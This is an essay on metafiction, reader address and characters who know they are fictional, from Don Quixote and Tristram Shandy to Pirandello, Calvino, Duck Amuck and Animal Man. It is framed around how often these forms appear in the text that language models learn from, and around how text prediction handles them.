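# Metafiction and fourth-wall breaking in the text that language models learn from

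## Metafiction, the fourth wall and text prediction: the terms

Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to the fact that it is a made-up story. The narrator may address the reader, a character may find out that he is invented, or the author may appear in the story. Writers have done this for centuries in novels and plays, and more recently in comics, games, fan fiction and collaborative online fiction. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of human writing, some of which is metafiction.

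The forms are easiest to see side by side. Here is the start of an ordinary story, invented for the purpose:

> Hobday put the kettle on and went to look for the cat. It was not in the yard. When he came back the kitchen was full of steam, and the back door, which he had shut, stood open.

With reader address, words that a narrator directs at the reader, it might run:

> Hobday put the kettle on and went to look for the cat. You will have guessed, dear reader, that it was not in the yard. When he came back the kitchen was full of steam and the back door stood open. I ask you to remember that he had shut it.

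With a fiction-aware character, one who knows or discovers that he is fictional:

> Hobday put the kettle on and went to look for the cat. It was not in the yard. When he returned, the back door he had shut was open. "Page one and already a mysterious door," said Hobday. "I am a fictional character, and nobody has even given me a first name."

And with an author figure, a character inside the story who appears there as its author:

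> Hobday put the kettle on and went to look for the cat. It was not in the yard. When he came back a woman with a notebook was sitting at his table. "I opened the door," she said. "I wrote you last winter, and I still haven't decided about the cat."

### Narrative levels and metalepsis

Narratologists, who study how stories work, describe the differences between these versions using narrative levels, the layers of a story. The simplest scheme, which CourseCompendium's glossary entry *Intradiegetic* sets out, has three levels: the world of the characters, the act of narrating it, and the real world of author and reader. Hobday, the kettle and the cat belong to the world of the characters. The voice that reports on them belongs to the narration and is as fictional as Hobday, even where it uses the word "I". The writer and reader of these lines belong to the real world.

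Three is the minimum number of levels. The French theorist Gérard Genette, who proposed the term, held that an act of telling is always one level outside what it tells, as The Living Handbook of Narratology's *Narrative Levels* (2014) explains. If Hobday told the cat a story, he would become a narrator himself, and the people in his story would be one level further in. They could tell stories too, and each story within a story would add another level.

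Metalepsis is Genette's name for a crossing between levels. *Metalepsis* (2016), in The Living Handbook of Narratology, quotes his definition, in which a narrator (or the person the narrator addresses) intrudes into the characters' world, or someone crosses in the opposite direction. Marie-Laure Ryan later split such crossings into two kinds. Rhetorical metalepsis "opens a small window that allows a quick glance across levels", and it ends after a few sentences with the boundary intact. Ontological metalepsis "opens a passage between levels", and the levels start to mix. In the Hobday versions, the narrator's request that the reader remember the door is rhetorical. So is Hobday's complaint about his missing first name, since he talks about the level above him but stays in his kitchen. The woman with the notebook is an ontological case because she comes in and sits down.

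Ryan's division is widely used, though Gobyn, in *Textual Effects of Metalepsis*, finds no consensus on how to define metalepsis. Monika Fludernik, another narratologist, counts four types to Ryan's two. She classifies as ontological metalepsis a passage in George Eliot's *Adam Bede* where the narrator invites the reader to come along into a clergyman's study, even though the move is only imagined. Anyone who classifies real text will constantly meet such borderline cases. A workable rule is to call the invitation rhetorical unless the reader then appears in the room and does something there.

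Genette thought metalepsis had either a comic or a fantastic effect. That seems to hold better for modern examples than for old ones. According to The Living Handbook of Narratology, studies of ancient literature have found writers using metalepsis in earnest, to strengthen the narrator's authority and make the story more credible.

### What counts as metafiction

William H. Gass, an American novelist and philosopher, coined "metafiction" in 1970 on the pattern of terms like "metalanguage", a language for talking about language. He applied it to writers such as Jorge Luis Borges and John Barth, who used the forms of existing fiction as material for new fiction. Neumann and Nünning (2012), in *Metanarration and Metafiction*, credit the term jointly to Gass and the critic Robert Scholes, whose essay *Metafiction* appeared the same year. Scholes opens the essay with a remark by Gass ("Many of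 the so-called anti-novels are really metafictions"), then gives his own definition of metafiction as fiction that absorbs the perspectives of literary criticism into itself. He thought it would tend to be short, because a long work must either lapse into a more basic kind of storytelling or risk losing its interest as fiction.

Patricia Waugh's much-quoted definition, in *Metafiction* (1984), covers writing that "self-consciously and systematically draws attention to its status as an artefact" to raise questions about how fiction relates to reality. This definition works well for a critic reading a whole novel, but less well for counting metafiction in a large body of text, because "systematically" excludes a novel with one stray "dear reader" and a writer's purpose is rarely visible in a single paragraph. The looser sense, any fiction that draws attention to itself as made up and told,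 is more useful for counting.

The looser sense blurs a distinction that Neumann and Nünning rightly draw between comments on the telling of a story, which they call metanarration, and comments on its being invented. A narrator who says "I shall come to the cat presently" is commenting on the telling, while one who says "There never was a cat" is admitting that the story is made up. Metanarration can have the opposite effect, creating the impression that a real person is recounting real events, and it also appears in non-fiction. In nineteenth-century realist novels, they write, such remarks mainly built trust between narrator and reader, whereas many novels of the later twentieth century used them for metafiction. The narrator in the reader-address version of Hobday's story therefore doesn't admit to inventing anything, and could be telling the truth about a neighbour. If that is right,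 a large number of "dear readers" in a body of text would be weak evidence about how often its characters say they are fictional.

They also borrow Werner Wolf's distinction between explicit and implicit metafiction, which affects counting too. Explicit metafiction consists of statements by a narrator or character that can be quoted on their own. Implicit metafiction works by showing, through events that contradict each other or become so implausible that the reader notices the story's construction. A search for telltale phrases would find much of the explicit kind but almost none of the implicit kind.

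The term "fourth wall" comes from the theatre. The philosopher Merel Semeijn, in *Breaking the fourth wall and (meta)fictional reference*, traces it to a 1758 essay on drama by Denis Diderot. To the characters, a room on a traditional stage has four walls, and the audience looks in through one of them. By extension, the fourth wall is the boundary between the fictional world and the actual one in any medium, including those, like the novel, where it has no physical location. A fourth-wall break is a moment when a character or narrator acknowledges the audience, the medium or the fiction.

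Semeijn's definition is narrower. She excludes stories in which the crossing is between an inner fiction and the story's own "reality", as in the film *The Purple Rose of Cairo*, where a character walks off a cinema screen. By her standard, the woman with the notebook doesn't break the fourth wall, because both she and her claim to have written Hobday are invented. The Living Handbook of Narratology reports a similar argument from the narratologist Françoise Lavocat, that metalepsis involves a reality inside the fiction, never the real one. This seems logically correct. But "I wrote you last winter" reads much the same whether the speaker is the real author or an invented one, and a program that learns from text has only the words. The broader definition, which includes author figures, is therefore better for describing what such a program learns from.

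### "I am a fictional character"

Hobday complains that he is a fictional character, and he is one. Within the story, though, he is a real man, so the claim is false there. Is his sentence part of the fiction, or is it a statement about the fiction?

Semeijn approaches this by way of a grid that crosses two questions. Is the speaker really asserting something, or only pretending to? And does the name stand for a person of flesh and blood, or for an invented character, a thing that authors make up? With Hobday in place of her examples, the grid looks like this:

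| | "Hobday" stands for a man | "Hobday" stands for an invented character |
|---|---|---|
| Real assertion | "In the story, Hobday has a cat." | "Hobday is an invented character." |
| Pretended assertion | "Hobday put the kettle on." | "I am a fictional character," said Hobday. |

Philosophers have names for three of these cells. "Hobday put the kettle on" is a fictional statement, in which the writer pretends to report a fact and nobody thinks she is lying. "Hobday is an invented character" is metafictional and true. "In the story, Hobday has a cat" is parafictional, a true report on what the fiction contains. Philosophers had not settled what belongs in the remaining cell, and Semeijn proposes the fourth-wall break.

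Her main example is a line from the James Bond film *On Her Majesty's Secret Service*, in which George Lazenby took over the part from Sean Connery. A woman runs away from Bond on a beach, and he says, "This never happened to the other fellow."

On one analysis, the line belongs only to the story. No actor plays Bond in Bond's world, so "the other fellow" refers to nobody and his remark is senseless. This is partly right, because the remark is bizarre coming from Bond. Other characters are confused when Deadpool, a comic-book hero who talks about his readers, makes such remarks in front of them. But the audience also learns something true from the line, that Connery's Bond never had this trouble, and the analysis leaves this out.

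On the rival analysis, the author interrupts the story. In what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls "pop-out", the pretence stops for a moment and someone makes a real assertion. In a film, that someone could be the actor, the scriptwriters or all of them together, and Semeijn settles on Lazenby for simplicity. Pop-out explains why the line is true and why it jolts the viewer, but it doesn't account for the fact that, in the story, Bond spoke those words on a beach.

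Semeijn argues that the same words perform two speech acts at once. One makes it true in the story that a character says something incoherent, which has no truth value. The other is a true statement, made in the actual world, about the story. Nobody crosses any boundary, and the comedy comes from the audience having to switch between the two readings.

This is persuasive for Bond, but the first half of it does not quite fit the bare "I am a fictional character". Bond's remark misfires because a phrase in it refers to nobody. Hobday's remark has no such phrase, so inside his story it is intelligible but false. It looks like a small repair to require only that the character's statement be false or senseless inside the story. Semeijn already allows that some theories would count Bond's remark as false.

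A story that breaks the fourth wall repeatedly is a harder case. If a character does so on every page, Semeijn suggests, the audience may stop treating the remarks as nonsense and accept that the character lives on both sides of the wall. They then play along, as though Deadpool could see them, and in effect a new fourth wall goes up behind the audience. She hypothesises that past some point no further break is possible. She offers no evidence from readers for this, but it agrees with common experience. Text prediction has a parallel, since another aside is the predictable continuation of a story that makes them habitually.

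### Guessing the next piece of text

A text predictor is a program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. After "Hobday put the kettle", it should give most of the probability to "on", a little to "down", and hardly any to "parliament". Saying that a predictor expects something means only that it assigns a high probability to it.

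The expectations come from training on a corpus, a body of text. For each passage, the program computes probabilities for the next piece of text. A procedure compares these with the piece that actually follows and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to give that piece a higher probability in future. Training repeats this an enormous number of times. To write, the program picks a piece according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing in the basic procedure labels a passage as fiction or separates the narrator from the characters, so narrative levels can affect the outcome only through the wording of the text.

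A chatbot is usually an assistant-tuned model, a text predictor that its developers have trained further to answer as a helpful assistant. This extra training changes its predictions, so how a chatbot writes doesn't directly reflect its original corpus.

Suppose one in twenty customers at a café orders soup (the number is invented). A cook who knows nothing about the next customer should put the chance of a soup order at one in twenty, which is the base rate. If the waiter says the customer is soaked and asking what's hot, the cook should expect a soup order, even though the base rate hasn't changed.

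Like the soup, fourth-wall breaks may have a very low base rate, meaning their frequency in the corpus regardless of context, but a high probability after the right opening. A cue is a feature of the preceding text that raises or lowers that probability. "Dear reader" in the first line or Deadpool's name might raise it, and the opening of a weather report might lower it. A predictor's prior is the probability it assigns from training alone, before the text supplies any evidence. A small share of metafiction in a corpus would therefore not by itself show that a model will rarely produce it.

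Writing on the web adds two forms. An author's note, often labeled A/N, is a remark the writer places before, after or inside a story. Out-of-character speech, often labeled OOC, is what a role-player says as themselves rather than as their character. In both, a real person speaks directly from the outermost level instead of through a character, and the label marks the switch.

Models do produce lines like Hobday's. Escouflaire's *Unintentionally Breaking the Fifth Wall* describes an unofficial add-on for the 2011 fantasy game *Skyrim* that uses a language model to let players talk freely with the game's characters. Some of those characters began to talk about video games, and one asked its player "what brings you to chat with me, if I'm just a video game character?" The cause could be a training corpus full of characters who talk this way. It could equally be assistant tuning, which teaches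 models to mention that they are AI systems, or the player's prompting, since one of the streamers in Escouflaire's examples worked to get such a remark out of a character. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know which of these forms are common in the text that models learn from and how they affect what a model predicts. Hardly anyone has measured even how common the forms are.

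## Novels and plays from Don Quixote to the 1980s

Miguel de Cervantes published the first part of *Don Quixote* in 1605. Its hero is a Spanish gentleman who has read so many romances of chivalry that he sets out to be a knight himself, with a farm labourer, Sancho Panza, as his squire. Early in the second part, published in 1615, the two men find out that the first part is on sale.

The scene takes up chapter 3, *Of the laughable conversation that passed between Don Quixote, Sancho Panza* in Standard Ebooks' edition, and is nearly all dialogue. Don Quixote, waiting for news of the book, can't see how it could exist when the blood of his enemies has hardly dried on his sword, and he supposes that a magician had a hand in it. Samson Carrasco, a young graduate, arrives with Sancho and says that more than twelve thousand copies are in print. Don Quixote says it must be pleasant for a man to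 see himself in print in his lifetime, provided the book speaks well of him, and asks which of his deeds readers value most. Carrasco says that opinions differ, with some readers favoring the windmills, and that some would have preferred fewer beatings.

Sancho starts correcting the book. He says nobody ever called his master's lady "Doña" Dulcinea, "so here already the history is wrong". When Carrasco mentions the capers Sancho cut in a blanket, after pranksters at an inn tossed him in one, Sancho replies that he cut them in the air. Carrasco also reports that readers complain that the author forgot to say who stole Sancho's donkey, and that Sancho is riding it again a little later. The first edition did contain this mistake. Sancho says he is too hungry to answer and goes home to eat. In the next chapter he explains the theft and blames the donkey's return on the historian or the printer.

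Don Quixote and Sancho believe the book is a history by a Moorish scholar, Cide Hamete Benengeli. Their corrections make sense only if they are real people whom a historian can get wrong, and nobody in the scene concludes that he is fictional. The scene is written like any other conversation in the novel, in the third person and past tense.

Cervantes took the joke further in response to a rival sequel, published in 1614 by a writer using the name Avellaneda. In chapter 59 Don Quixote hears two guests at an inn discussing the rival book, and he changes his route to prove it false. In chapter 72 he meets Don Álvaro Tarfe, a character from Avellaneda's book, and has him declare before a local mayor that this is not the Don Quixote he knew. Tarfe's move from one author's fiction into another's is a clear example of ontological metalepsis, though everyone present still believes himself to be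 real.

### Narrators who talk to their readers

Laurence Sterne's *Tristram Shandy*, published in nine volumes between 1759 and 1767, is the fictional autobiography of a man who constantly digresses. In the fourth volume he realizes that he has been writing for a year and has covered only the first day of his life. He tells the story in the first person and often interrupts it, in the present tense, to address his readers. "How could you, Madam, be so inattentive in reading the last chapter?" he asks one of them. When she protests that she missed nothing, he sends her back to reread the chapter, talks about her to the other readers while she is gone, and questions her when she returns.

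"Madam" has lines to speak and a task to carry out, so she is as much Sterne's invention as Tristram is. The actual reader only overhears the two of them. Sterne also plays with the book as a physical object. He prints a black page for the death of a parson, leaves a blank one on which readers may draw the attractive Widow Wadman, and skips ten page numbers where Tristram claims to have torn out a chapter. A plain-text copy loses these features but keeps Tristram's remarks about them. Yet Tristram never admits to being made up, and presents himself as a man having trouble writing his memoirs.

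The best-known reader address in English is "Reader, I married him," from Charlotte Brontë's *Jane Eyre* (1847). *The reader in the text across time and genres* (Claridge, 2025) uses it as the opening example. Jane addresses the reader with one word and returns to the past-tense story in the same sentence. She addresses the reader at greater length when a chapter begins at an inn. She compares a new chapter in a novel to a new scene in a play, asks the reader to imagine the room, and describes it in the present tense, with herself sitting there in her cloak and bonnet. On the original title page, the book is called an autobiography, and Jane's asides support that claim because a woman writing her life story would expect readers.

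William Makepeace Thackeray's narrator in *Vanity Fair* (1847–48) argues with his readers. A "carping reader" wants to know why Amelia, whom everyone loved at school, gets such a cold reception from women in society. "My dear sir," the narrator answers, there were no men at the school except an old dancing-master. The narrator also gives inconsistent accounts of his relation to the characters, which Thackeray apparently saw no need to reconcile. Late in the book he claims to have met them on a tour of Germany and calls his history true in every word, but on the last page he treats them as puppets, telling some children to shut up the box because the play is over.

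In Anthony Trollope's *Barchester Towers* (1857), two unsuitable men pursue a rich young widow, Eleanor Bold, for her money. The narrator interrupts the story to assure the "gentle-hearted reader" that she will marry neither, giving away what a novelist would normally keep in suspense. He then explains that an author and his readers ought to trust each other. Henry James called this habit of Trollope's "a terrible crime" in his 1884 essay "The Art of Fiction". He objected to the admission that author and reader were only making believe, and that the story could take any turn the reader liked.

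Eleanor never hears the promise. Her suitors go on pursuing her for most of the novel, and she makes the same mistakes about them that she would have made anyway. Addresses to the reader usually leave the characters unaffected in this way, and a rough test is whether their later actions would still make sense if the passage were deleted. Claridge remarks that an aside to the reader in one of Walter Pater's essays could easily be cut from its surroundings, and the same is true of almost every example from Brontë, Thackeray and Trollope. These passages affect the reader's suspense or sympathy. Cervantes's scene could not be deleted so easily, because Don Quixote later changes his route based on what he has heard about a book.

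### Counting the readers

Two scholars have counted how often writers address readers, and at first sight their results conflict.

Claridge searched for the word "reader" in 34.3 million words of British fiction, drama, letters, treatises and other non-fiction from 1710 to 1920. She found 3,039 uses and sorted them by hand into direct address ("Reader, I married him"), third-person references to whoever is reading ("the reader will remember"), and mentions of some reader within the text. The last row of the table is approximate because it is the product of her two sets of figures.

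| | 1710–1780 | 1780–1850 | 1850–1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reader" per million words | 120 | 99 | 52.5 |
| Share that is direct address | 7% | 13.6% | 6% |
| Direct address per million words | about 8 | about 13 | about 3 |

The word became less than half as frequent, while direct address rose and then fell. *Jane Eyre* accounts for 31 cases of direct address, and without it the share for the middle period, which covers seventy years, drops from 13.6% to 10.8%.

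In *‘This, reader, is no fiction’*, Kirilloff (2018) studied 2,000 American and British novels written between 1800 and 1923. Her program removed the dialogue and then picked out sentences containing keywords such as "reader", "you" and "this story". She found direct address to the reader in 1,864 of the novels, with an average of 49 instances in each. The average stayed steady over time, but writers used "reader" less and "you" more. Male authors addressed their readers more often than female authors and were more likely to use the word "reader".

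The two counts are compatible, because the practice Kirilloff tracked continued after "reader", the one word Claridge tracked, went out of fashion. At Claridge's rates, a 100,000-word novel would contain between five and twelve uses of "reader", so most of Kirilloff's 49 are probably "you" or another keyword, although the two collections differ too much for an exact comparison.

The meaning of "you" therefore matters. One of Kirilloff's examples is a passage about slaughterhouse work in Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*: "your knife is slippery, and you are toiling like mad". Sinclair is drawing the reader in, but the "you" could equally mean any worker in that position. Claridge avoided this ambiguity by not counting the pronoun, and so missed much of the direct address to readers. Kirilloff's figure probably includes some sentences in which "you" doesn't refer to anyone in particular.

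Kirilloff contrasts her result with the critic Garrett Stewart's view that modernism made reader address covert at the start of the twentieth century. The novels she studied show no drop, but they stop in 1923, when modernist fiction had barely begun, so they offer little evidence about what followed. Kirilloff has since built a database of 60,000 instances of reader address from the Victorian era to the present. She uses it to argue that writers have always both drawn readers in and distanced them, which makes it harder to divide the history into neat periods.

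Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of characters who know they are fictional. Claims that such characters became common in the twentieth century are based on critics' lists of well-known books, which over-represent unusual ones.

### Characters who confront their makers

Miguel de Unamuno, a Spanish philosopher and novelist, published *Mist* (*Niebla*) in 1914. For thirty chapters it is a fairly ordinary story about Augusto Pérez, a rich and aimless young man whose fiancée runs off with someone else. Augusto thinks of killing himself. He has read an essay by Unamuno that touches on suicide, so he takes the train to Salamanca to ask him for advice.

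From this point Unamuno himself narrates in the first person. He receives Augusto in his study and tells him that he can't kill himself because he isn't alive and exists only in his author's imagination. Augusto is horrified, then argues that perhaps Unamuno is the fictional one, a mere pretext for bringing Augusto's story into the world. He reminds Unamuno of having written that Don Quixote is more real than Cervantes. Unamuno loses his temper and announces that he will have Augusto die. Augusto, who came to discuss suicide, now begs to live. When begging fails, he warns that Unamuno will die too, when God stops dreaming him, and so will everyone who reads the story. Augusto goes home, eats an enormous supper and dies, leaving a telegram to tell Unamuno that he has got his way.

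Every event after the conversation depends on it, so the passage couldn't be cut as Trollope's could. Yet Unamuno hardly addresses the reader in it. Two men talk in a room, in ordinary dialogue, and the scene is metafictional because of what they discuss. Unamuno also has a friend of Augusto's write the book's prologue. The friend insists that the death was suicide, and Unamuno replies with a note threatening to kill him as well.

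Unlike the character in *Mist*, who learns that he is fictional, the characters in Pirandello's *Six Characters in Search of an Author* have always known they are, and they struggle to get anyone to believe them. Halperen (2023), in *Six Characters in Search of an Author by Luigi Pirandello*, dates the first production to 1921 and the English translation to 1922. A theatre company is rehearsing a Pirandello play that the Manager says nobody understands. In the Italian text it is one of Pirandello's real plays, *The Rules of the Game*, according to LitCharts' *Six Characters in Search of an Author Summary*. A family in mourning walks in, and the Father says they are looking for an author, but the Manager replies that there isn't one there.

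The family's author imagined them and then declined to write their play. The Step-Daughter remembers visiting him at his desk at twilight, trying to tempt him with scenes. The company laughs at first, and the Manager orders the property man to turn the family out. He becomes interested only when they start quarrelling about their past, because he sees a play in it.

In the third act of Pirandello's *Six Characters in Search of an Author*, the Father objects to the word "illusion" because what the actors treat as a game of art is the characters' "sole reality". He asks the Manager who he is, and the Manager answers, "I am myself." The Father replies that the Manager's old illusions about himself mean nothing to him now, and that what the Manager takes for reality today will look like an illusion tomorrow. A character's reality is fixed, the Father argues, so a character is more real than the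 Manager.

This argument is weak because it treats "unchanging" as if it meant "real", when a man whose opinions change has existed throughout. The Manager partly recognises this when he answers that everyone changes. But the argument suits the Father, who is condemned to repeat the most shameful moment of his life for ever and wants some dignity in return. The Manager then complains that he has never heard of a character stepping out of his part to make speeches. The Father replies that this is because authors usually hide the labour of creation.

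Pirandello wrote plays, so the printed text consists of speakers' names, speeches and stage directions in the present tense, with no narrator to say "dear reader". The signs of metafiction are words like "author", "character" and "illusion", and the disbelief of whoever is listening.

In Flann O'Brien's *At Swim-Two-Birds* (1939), the characters know they are fictional and treat being characters as a bad job. A Dublin student is writing a novel about a novelist named Dermot Trellis, who makes his own characters live with him at the Red Swan Hotel so he can make sure they don't drink. Trellis controls them only while he is awake, so they start drugging him and live as they like while he sleeps. One man, whom Trellis created as a seducer, marries and settles down. Trellis also has a son by a woman he invented. The son inherits his gift for writing, and the other characters persuade him to write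 a story in which Trellis is tortured and then stands trial before them. A servant accidentally saves Trellis when she lights a fire with some pages of his manuscript, because the characters existed only on those pages.

The student in O'Brien's *At Swim-Two-Birds* holds that a novel should be "a self-evident sham" and that its characters should have a private life and a decent standard of living. The theory is a joke, but it makes some sense. The book has three layers of authorship, and O'Brien moves between them with headings and abrupt changes of style, so readers who open it at random may need a page or two to find out whose story they are reading.

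### Borges on why it disturbs us

The Argentine short-story writer Jorge Luis Borges reviewed O'Brien's novel the year it came out. Ten years later, in the essay "Partial Magic in the *Quixote*", he tried to explain why such books cause unease. The essay's last passage, which a newspaper reprinted as *Jorge Luis Borges on fiction and reality*, starts with a map so complete that it has to include a map of itself, which includes another, and so on for ever. Borges then asks why it bothers us that Don Quixote reads the *Quixote* or that Hamlet watches *Hamlet*. He answers that if characters can be readers and spectators, then we, who read and watch them, "can be fictitious".

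The argument seems to be that being a reader doesn't prove one is outside a novel. A person holding a novel assumes he is outside it because he is the one reading it, but Don Quixote is also a reader, and he is inside a novel. This gives no reason to think we are probably fictional, and Borges claims only that the scenes "suggest" we could be.

The obvious reply to Borges is that Don Quixote has never read anything. Cervantes only wrote that he did, whereas someone reading Borges's essay really is reading. Don Quixote would say the same about himself with equal confidence, but only if an author wrote the line for him. The disagreement depends on whether a fictional character could have experiences. If not, anyone who notices himself reading can conclude that he isn't fictional. The unease tends to persist after this reply, so Borges may well be right about its cause even if his inference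 fails.

Borges's examples don't quite match his summary of them. Carrasco tells Don Quixote about the book, but Don Quixote doesn't read it in that scene. Hamlet watches a different play, about a murder much like his father's, and Borges concedes earlier in the essay that the imperfect match weakens the effect. Augusto's threat in *Mist* is a better illustration, because he tells readers outright that they will share his fate.

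Others have drawn conclusions that go beyond a bare possibility. A speaker in Literary Hub's *What Borges Learned from Cervantes* takes the passage to mean that fiction and reality are interchangeable. González (2025), in *Escisión y circularidad, o el doble sueño que confunde*, uses Borges's story "The Circular Ruins" to argue almost the opposite. In the story, a man who has dreamed another man into existence discovers that he is himself somebody's dream. González thinks this shows how solid dreams are, since they can make up a whole world on their own, and that this is why the discovery brings relief as well as terror. The story supports this reading to some extent, because the dreamer learns what he is just after flames fail to burn him.

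### Barth, Fowles and Calvino

By the late 1960s some novelists had made the author's problems their main subject. The title story of John Barth's linked collection *Lost in the Funhouse* (1968) follows Ambrose, a thirteen-year-old boy, on a family trip to the seaside. The third-person narrator keeps interrupting the story with remarks that could come from a creative-writing manual, explaining what italics are for and what the beginning of a story is supposed to achieve. While the family is still in the car, the narrator complains, "So far there's been no real dialogue, very little sensory detail". Ambrose hears none of this, but the narrator's anxiety about finishing the story comes to resemble the boy's anxiety about finding his way out of the funhouse.

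"Frame-Tale", another piece in the book, consists of ten words, "Once upon a time there was a story that began", which the reader is meant to cut out and join into a twisted loop so that they repeat endlessly. "Menelaiad" nests stories inside stories until the quotation marks are seven deep. In "Autobiography", the story itself narrates and complains about its father, Barth. "Life-Story" is about a writer who suspects that he is a character in somebody else's fiction, and who is writing about a man with the same suspicion. He attacks the reader, whom he calls a "print-oriented bastard", for keeping him alive by reading on. Here a character who suspects he is fictional uses the language of reader address, so the two forms can appear in the same paragraph.

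John Fowles's *The French Lieutenant's Woman* (1969) imitates a Victorian novel for twelve chapters. It is set in 1867 and has an omniscient narrator, who ends chapter 12 by asking who Sarah, the mysterious woman of the title, really is. Chapter 13 opens: "I do not know. This story I am telling is all imagination." The narration has shifted from past to present tense, and the narrator is now a novelist of the 1960s. He explains that he has been pretending to know his characters' minds because Victorian novelists pretended to, but that modern novelists have to leave their characters free. As an example, he says he ordered his hero, Charles, to walk straight back to Lyme Regis, but Charles went down to a dairy instead.

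The narrator expects the reader to protest that a character is either real or imaginary. He answers that people don't treat even their own past as quite real, but dress it up and edit it. This argument is similar to Borges's but more modest, since it assumes only that people make up stories about themselves. The narrator then goes back to Sarah and to the past tense.

Charles learns none of this. In chapter 55 the author, appearing as a bearded stranger, sits down opposite him on a train, stares at him while he sleeps, and wonders what to do with him. The author tosses a coin to decide which of two endings will come last. Charles wakes, sees him and takes him for a gambler or a lunatic. Fowles puts an author figure in the story world, as Unamuno did, but Charles, like Trollope's Eleanor, doesn't know what the reader has been told.

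The narrator of Italo Calvino's *If on a winter's night a traveler* (1979, in English 1981) begins by telling "you" that you are about to start reading Italo Calvino's new novel, and advises you to relax. The "you" then becomes a character. You bought the book in a shop, and you settle down to read it. It opens in a railway station, where smoke from a locomotive hides part of the first paragraph. After some pages the text repeats because of a binding error, so you take the book back to the shop, where you meet Ludmilla, another reader whose copy has the same fault. The replacement turns out to be a different novel, which also breaks off, and this keeps happening until you have read the openings of ten novels. At the end you are married to Ludmilla and have almost finished *If on a winter's night a traveler*.

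Most reader address is brief, but Calvino's second person continues for chapters in the present tense, and the "you" soon does things that the person holding the book has never done. This becomes an ontological crossing under the rule that a reader must appear in the scene and act there, though no sentence marks the point where the addressed reader becomes a character.

In Paul Auster's *City of Glass* (1985), a writer of detective stories gets phone calls for a private detective named Paul Auster and decides to impersonate him. When he later looks up the only Paul Auster in the phone book, he finds another writer, who is working on an essay about who really wrote *Don Quixote*.

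### What recurs on the page

A few textual marks recur in these books, and all of them also appear in writing unrelated to metafiction.

| Mark | In these books | Also found in |
|---|---|---|
| "You" outside dialogue | Calvino's "you", who buys the book | Instructions, letters, "you" meaning anyone |
| The word "reader" | "Reader, I married him" | Prefaces, treatises, essays |
| Talk of chapters and pages | Sterne's "Madam", sent back a chapter | Textbooks, histories |
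| A present-tense interruption of a past-tense story | Fowles's "I do not know" | Memoirs, general remarks |
| "Author", "character" or "story" in dialogue | Pirandello's Father | Any conversation about books |

Claridge found the word "reader" in 78% of the treatises in her collection and 70% of the fiction, so the word alone does little to distinguish the two. Direct address distinguishes them better, since it makes up 13% of the uses in fiction and 1.5% of those in treatises. A search for "dear reader" would miss more than half of the direct addresses she found, because they have no adjective. It would also miss the third-person form, "the reader", which is six times as common as direct address in fiction.

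A combination of signs is better evidence than a single one. If a past-tense story switches to the present, a first-person voice appears that belongs to no character, and the voice mentions a chapter, the passage is very likely a comment on how the story is told, though it may not admit that the story is invented. When a character learns that he is in a book, the best evidence is usually dialogue in which someone claims to be a character or an author and someone else calls him mad. A search for such dialogue would still miss the conversation in *Don Quixote* where two men correct the details of a history. A search could find that scene only by matching the speakers' names to the book they are discussing.

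## Comics, cartoons and video games whose characters know the medium

A comic-strip character can see evidence that he is in a comic, such as the black lines around his panel and the inked words above his head, whereas Don Quixote learns about his book from a man who has heard what its readers say. In *Little Nemo in Slumberland*, an early twentieth-century American newspaper strip, Nemo and his friends get so hungry that they tear off the lines of their panels and eat the letters of the title. Nemo worries that this will upset the artist. In a later strip, the scenery vanishes, a panel collapses on him, and he cries, "Oh Mama! Look what the artist has done to me!"

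Both strips appear in a long list of such scenes on TV Tropes, a wiki where fans catalogue recurring storytelling devices. They call this one medium awareness. A character notices or uses parts of the medium that shouldn't exist in his world, such as captions, subtitles or background music. The editors remark that the device is usually "used for a joke or two" and then forgotten.

A character can notice the medium without knowing that he is invented, just as a newsreader can talk about cameras and be a real person. When a shoe hits the cartoon cat Garfield and the word "SPLUT!" appears above him, he objects that shoes don't go "splut", but he draws no conclusion about himself. Neumann and Nünning draw a similar distinction between comments on the telling of a story and comments on its being made up.

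### Daffy Duck and the eraser

In *Duck Amuck*, a seven-minute Warner Bros. cartoon that Chuck Jones directed in 1953, Daffy Duck argues throughout with whoever is drawing him. He enters as a musketeer, and the background disappears, leaving him on a white screen. He asks the unseen animator for scenery and gets a farmyard. While he changes into farm clothes and starts singing "Old MacDonald", the farm is replaced by snow, and the snow is later replaced by Hawaii. An eraser rubs him out, and Daffy, now only a voice, asks where he is. He comes back as a cowboy with a silent guitar. When he demands a close-up, the camera moves in until his bloodshot eyes fill the picture. At the end the view widens to show Bugs Bunny at the drawing table, and he turns to the audience and says, "Ain't I a stinker?"

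Daffy Duck suffers throughout *Duck Amuck*, but he never wonders whether he exists. Like an actor with an incompetent crew, he calls for sound and colour, changes costume to suit each new set, and complains of humiliation. He wants the cartoon to go on. His rage is funny because he comes back unharmed each time. The ending reveals that Bugs Bunny is the animator, which keeps the exchange between animator and character inside the fiction because Bugs is also a cartoon character.

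### The hero who meets his writer

Grant Morrison, who wrote the DC comic *Animal Man* from 1988 to 1990, treated much the same situation as a disaster. Its hero, Buddy Baker, is a minor superhero who has a wife and two children and can borrow the abilities of nearby animals. *Heed the Coyote Gospel* (Diep, 2022) follows the story from its fifth issue, which introduces Crafty, a parody of Wile E. Coyote. Crafty is sick of the violence in his cartoon and confronts its creator, a human cartoonist. The cartoonist offers peace in the cartoon world if Crafty will suffer in "the second reality", which is Buddy's. In Buddy's world, a truck runs Crafty over, his body slowly knits itself together, and the driver hunts him for a year. Crafty dies at a crossroads with his arms spread, while the cartoonist's hand reaches into the picture to colour his blood red.

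An animal that recovers from every injury is a standard cartoon gag. Morrison's narration describes the injuries in detail, and its first word is "Pain". Crafty is mute, so only the reader learns where he came from.

Buddy learns that he is a fictional character much later, in issue 19, when he turns round, stares out of the page in shock and says, "I can see you!" Afterwards he talks sombrely with another character about what it might mean to exist for an audience's entertainment. Killers then murder his family, and in issue 26 he meets Morrison and asks to have them back. Morrison admits to controlling his life and to being the villain from Buddy's point of view, and tells him that people in the real world will gladly make characters suffer for their own amusement. The scene is close to Augusto's visit to Unamuno in *Mist*, except that Buddy gets his family back after Morrison first refuses.

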